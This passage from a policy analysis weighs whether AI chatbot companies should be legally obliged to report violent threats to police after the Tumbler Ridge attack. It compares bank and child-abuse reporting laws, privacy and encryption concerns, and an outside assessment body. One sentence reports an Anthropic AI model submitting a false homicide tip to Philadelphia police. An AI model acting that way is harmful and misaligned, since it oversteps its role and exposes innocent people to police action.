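| Who answers for mistakes | The company, mainly if someone sues | The company, for ignoring the law or reporting recklessly | The body for its judgements, the company for withholding cases |

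If companies decide for themselves when to report, OpenAI could tighten its threshold again next year without asking anyone. It can change its rules quickly, which is useful when the technology changes every few months, but the public mostly learns about a bad rule after someone has been hurt.

A legal duty would help only if its threshold were lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025. If Parliament had copied OpenAI's "credible and imminent" standard into law, the company could have made the same decision about Van Rootselaar without breaking it. A rule based on reasonable suspicion would probably have required a report, at least if the employees' concerns were as serious as the plaintiffs allege.

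Since 2024, Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act has required hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, even if the crime has not happened yet. However, the rule may not cover ordinary ChatGPT chats, because it is debatable whether a company "hosts" a private conversation between a user and its own chatbot.

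Kitson reported that some people want independent bodies to write the reporting rules, assess threats and manage data sharing while protecting users' anonymity. The OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police could have gone to such a body instead of leaving the decision to their bosses. The body could also compare cases from several companies, which no single company can do.

The drawbacks are delay and a new collection of very private messages. The body would need staff at all hours, and it could not keep a user anonymous while checking that person's history of violence. Canada's proposed Digital Safety Commission may not suit this work, because supervising companies is a different job from deciding urgently whether one teenager is dangerous.

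### The case for a legal duty

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports as banks do. He told The New York Times (republished in The Star) that the police, not company employees, should judge which threats are credible.

His main argument is that companies may have an incentive not to report users. To report a user, a company may have to show the police what its own chatbot said, and in a conversation about a mass shooting, the replies could include scenarios useful to an attacker. Marple said OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflected badly on its technology. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer has made a related complaint about the missing replies in his client's case. A legal duty to report could require companies to disclose the full exchange.

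Marple also thinks a threat is in some ways easier to judge in a chat than in a search query such as "how to bomb", which reveals almost nothing about its author. He accepts that novelists, people with fantasies and researchers testing chatbots would cause false alarms.

CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, makes a similar case. It notes that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, and argues that "no institution should be trusted to set its own reporting standards" when public safety is at risk. It also cites health professionals, but that comparison is weaker because Ontario's health privacy law, for example, allows but does not require them to disclose information to prevent serious bodily harm.

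The bank model has problems. American banks and other financial businesses, such as casinos and money-transfer companies, filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks generally have 30 days to file a report, which is far too long if someone is about to attack a school. The law also forbids them to tell the customer, so a chatbot law that copied the whole system would stop companies from telling users they had been reported. Marple's proposal needs a shorter deadline and a separate decision about what to tell users.

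The families and the province share Marple's view that the decision should not have been OpenAI's alone, but their lawsuits argue that existing law already required the company to act. Jay Edelson, the families' lawyer, told Bond that the harm came from "decisions made by people at OpenAI". A new reporting law would apply only to future cases, and OpenAI could cite it as a sign that there was no such duty before. The plaintiffs could answer that legislatures often pass laws to clarify duties that courts already recognise.

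The province's strongest argument is that one call could have prevented the attack. That remains unproved, but a reporting law can be worthwhile without preventing every attack if it prevents enough harm to justify its effects on everyone else.

### The case against

Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera in an article republished by the Grenada Chronicle that the question of a reporting duty is "extraordinarily difficult", particularly for companies that do not already screen chats for threats. She said that forcing them to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far for me". But she also said it was hard to dismiss the concern that AI gives people information that could help them carry out mass killings.

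Her objection is weaker when a company already monitors its users. After the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas, OpenAI set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator that alerts staff to worrying activity on ChatGPT, according to The Star. A law requiring OpenAI to report what its reviewers find would not create that surveillance, but it would make it more serious for users, who could be arrested as well as lose their accounts.

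Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, raised a constitutional problem with Marple's plan. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. Zadig said that if the law required companies to do police work, they might become government agents, and their investigations might become unreasonable searches. A court could then exclude the evidence, which could make it harder to convict the violent people the law was meant to stop.

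Marple's supporters can answer that a law could require companies to report threats they already know about without requiring them to search for others. Zadig's objection is much weaker against such a law than against one that requires companies to scan every chat.

Michael German, the former FBI agent, told The New York Times that police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that a legal duty to report would encourage companies to report too much, because they lack the context to judge a threat.

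As a made-up example, suppose a law fined a company $850,000 for every dangerous user it failed to report, and each report cost the company $100 in staff time. The company would save money by reporting anyone with more than about a one in 8,500 chance of being dangerous (100 ÷ 850,000). Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by punishing only deliberate failures to report and also penalising reckless reports.

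CIGI's example is Tumbler Ridge, where the police knew the household's history and OpenAI did not. This supports CIGI's doubts about whether companies can judge danger, but it also supports Marple's view that the police should judge it.

Mandatory reporting would be harder still to apply to services that cannot read their users' messages. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), an interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, describes automatic reports to police as more complicated than they sound. A law requiring every service to look for threats might force a company to abandon strong encryption. Requiring companies to report only the threats they have read would avoid this, but it would miss people who plan violence on a service that cannot see their messages.

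### The law on child sexual abuse material

American law already requires online companies to report one kind of content, apparent child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of such material on its service must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. Canada has had a similar law since 2011.

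The American law answers part of Zadig's objection because it does not require companies to monitor users or search for the material. Courts have generally treated companies that choose to scan as private parties, not government agents. But in 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed. A law on violent chats would be less open to legal challenge if it required someone at the company to read a conversation before sending it to the police.

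Human review also helps prevent careless automated reports. Al Jazeera reported in October that an Anthropic AI model had submitted a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia.

**A reporting law with no duty to search leaves a large gap.** In 2023 Apple made 267 reports of child sexual abuse material, while Google made more than a million, probably in large part because Apple looked for much less. If a violence law worked the same way, a company could avoid making most reports by firing its reviewers. Lawmakers could require large chatbot companies to have some system for handling serious threats, but the more precisely they told companies what to scan for, the more Zadig's objection would apply.

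A large number of reports can also cause problems. The national center received about 36 million in 2023, and Stanford researchers found the following year that police struggled to tell which were urgent. Mistakes can be hard to undo. In 2021 Google flagged photographs that a San Francisco father had taken of his young son for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google would not restore his account.

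Violent messages differ from images of child sexual abuse mainly in what a reviewer has to decide. Such an image is illegal in itself and records harm to a child. A violent message is usually legal to write and may be fiction, a joke or a fantasy, so the reviewer has to guess what its author will do next.

Software can also recognise copies of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* says the company uses blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, alongside a classifier. No such list can exist for conversations that lead to murder, so the error rates would be much higher.

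### What a workable duty could look like

It would probably be best to copy the child-abuse law's division of labour but not its definition of what to report. A company would report cases its staff had read and found seriously worrying, and trained assessors at an outside body would decide which ones the police needed to see. In an emergency, the company would call the police directly.

The law could also require executives who overrule reviewers to give a written reason that a regulator can inspect. If the plaintiffs are right about June 2025, this rule would have addressed the alleged failure more directly than any new monitoring.

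Users should know the rules before they use the service. If the assessors clear someone, that person should normally be told about the report afterwards and have a way to challenge a ban or correct a record. Companies would need protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes, or they might report as little as the law allowed. That protection should not cover reports they knew to be false.

A Canadian law would also need a legal way for companies in the United States to send warnings to Canadian police, because the American exception for emergencies does not clearly cover the RCMP. Unless the two governments agree on a direct channel, a warning about someone in Canada might have to go through the FBI first.
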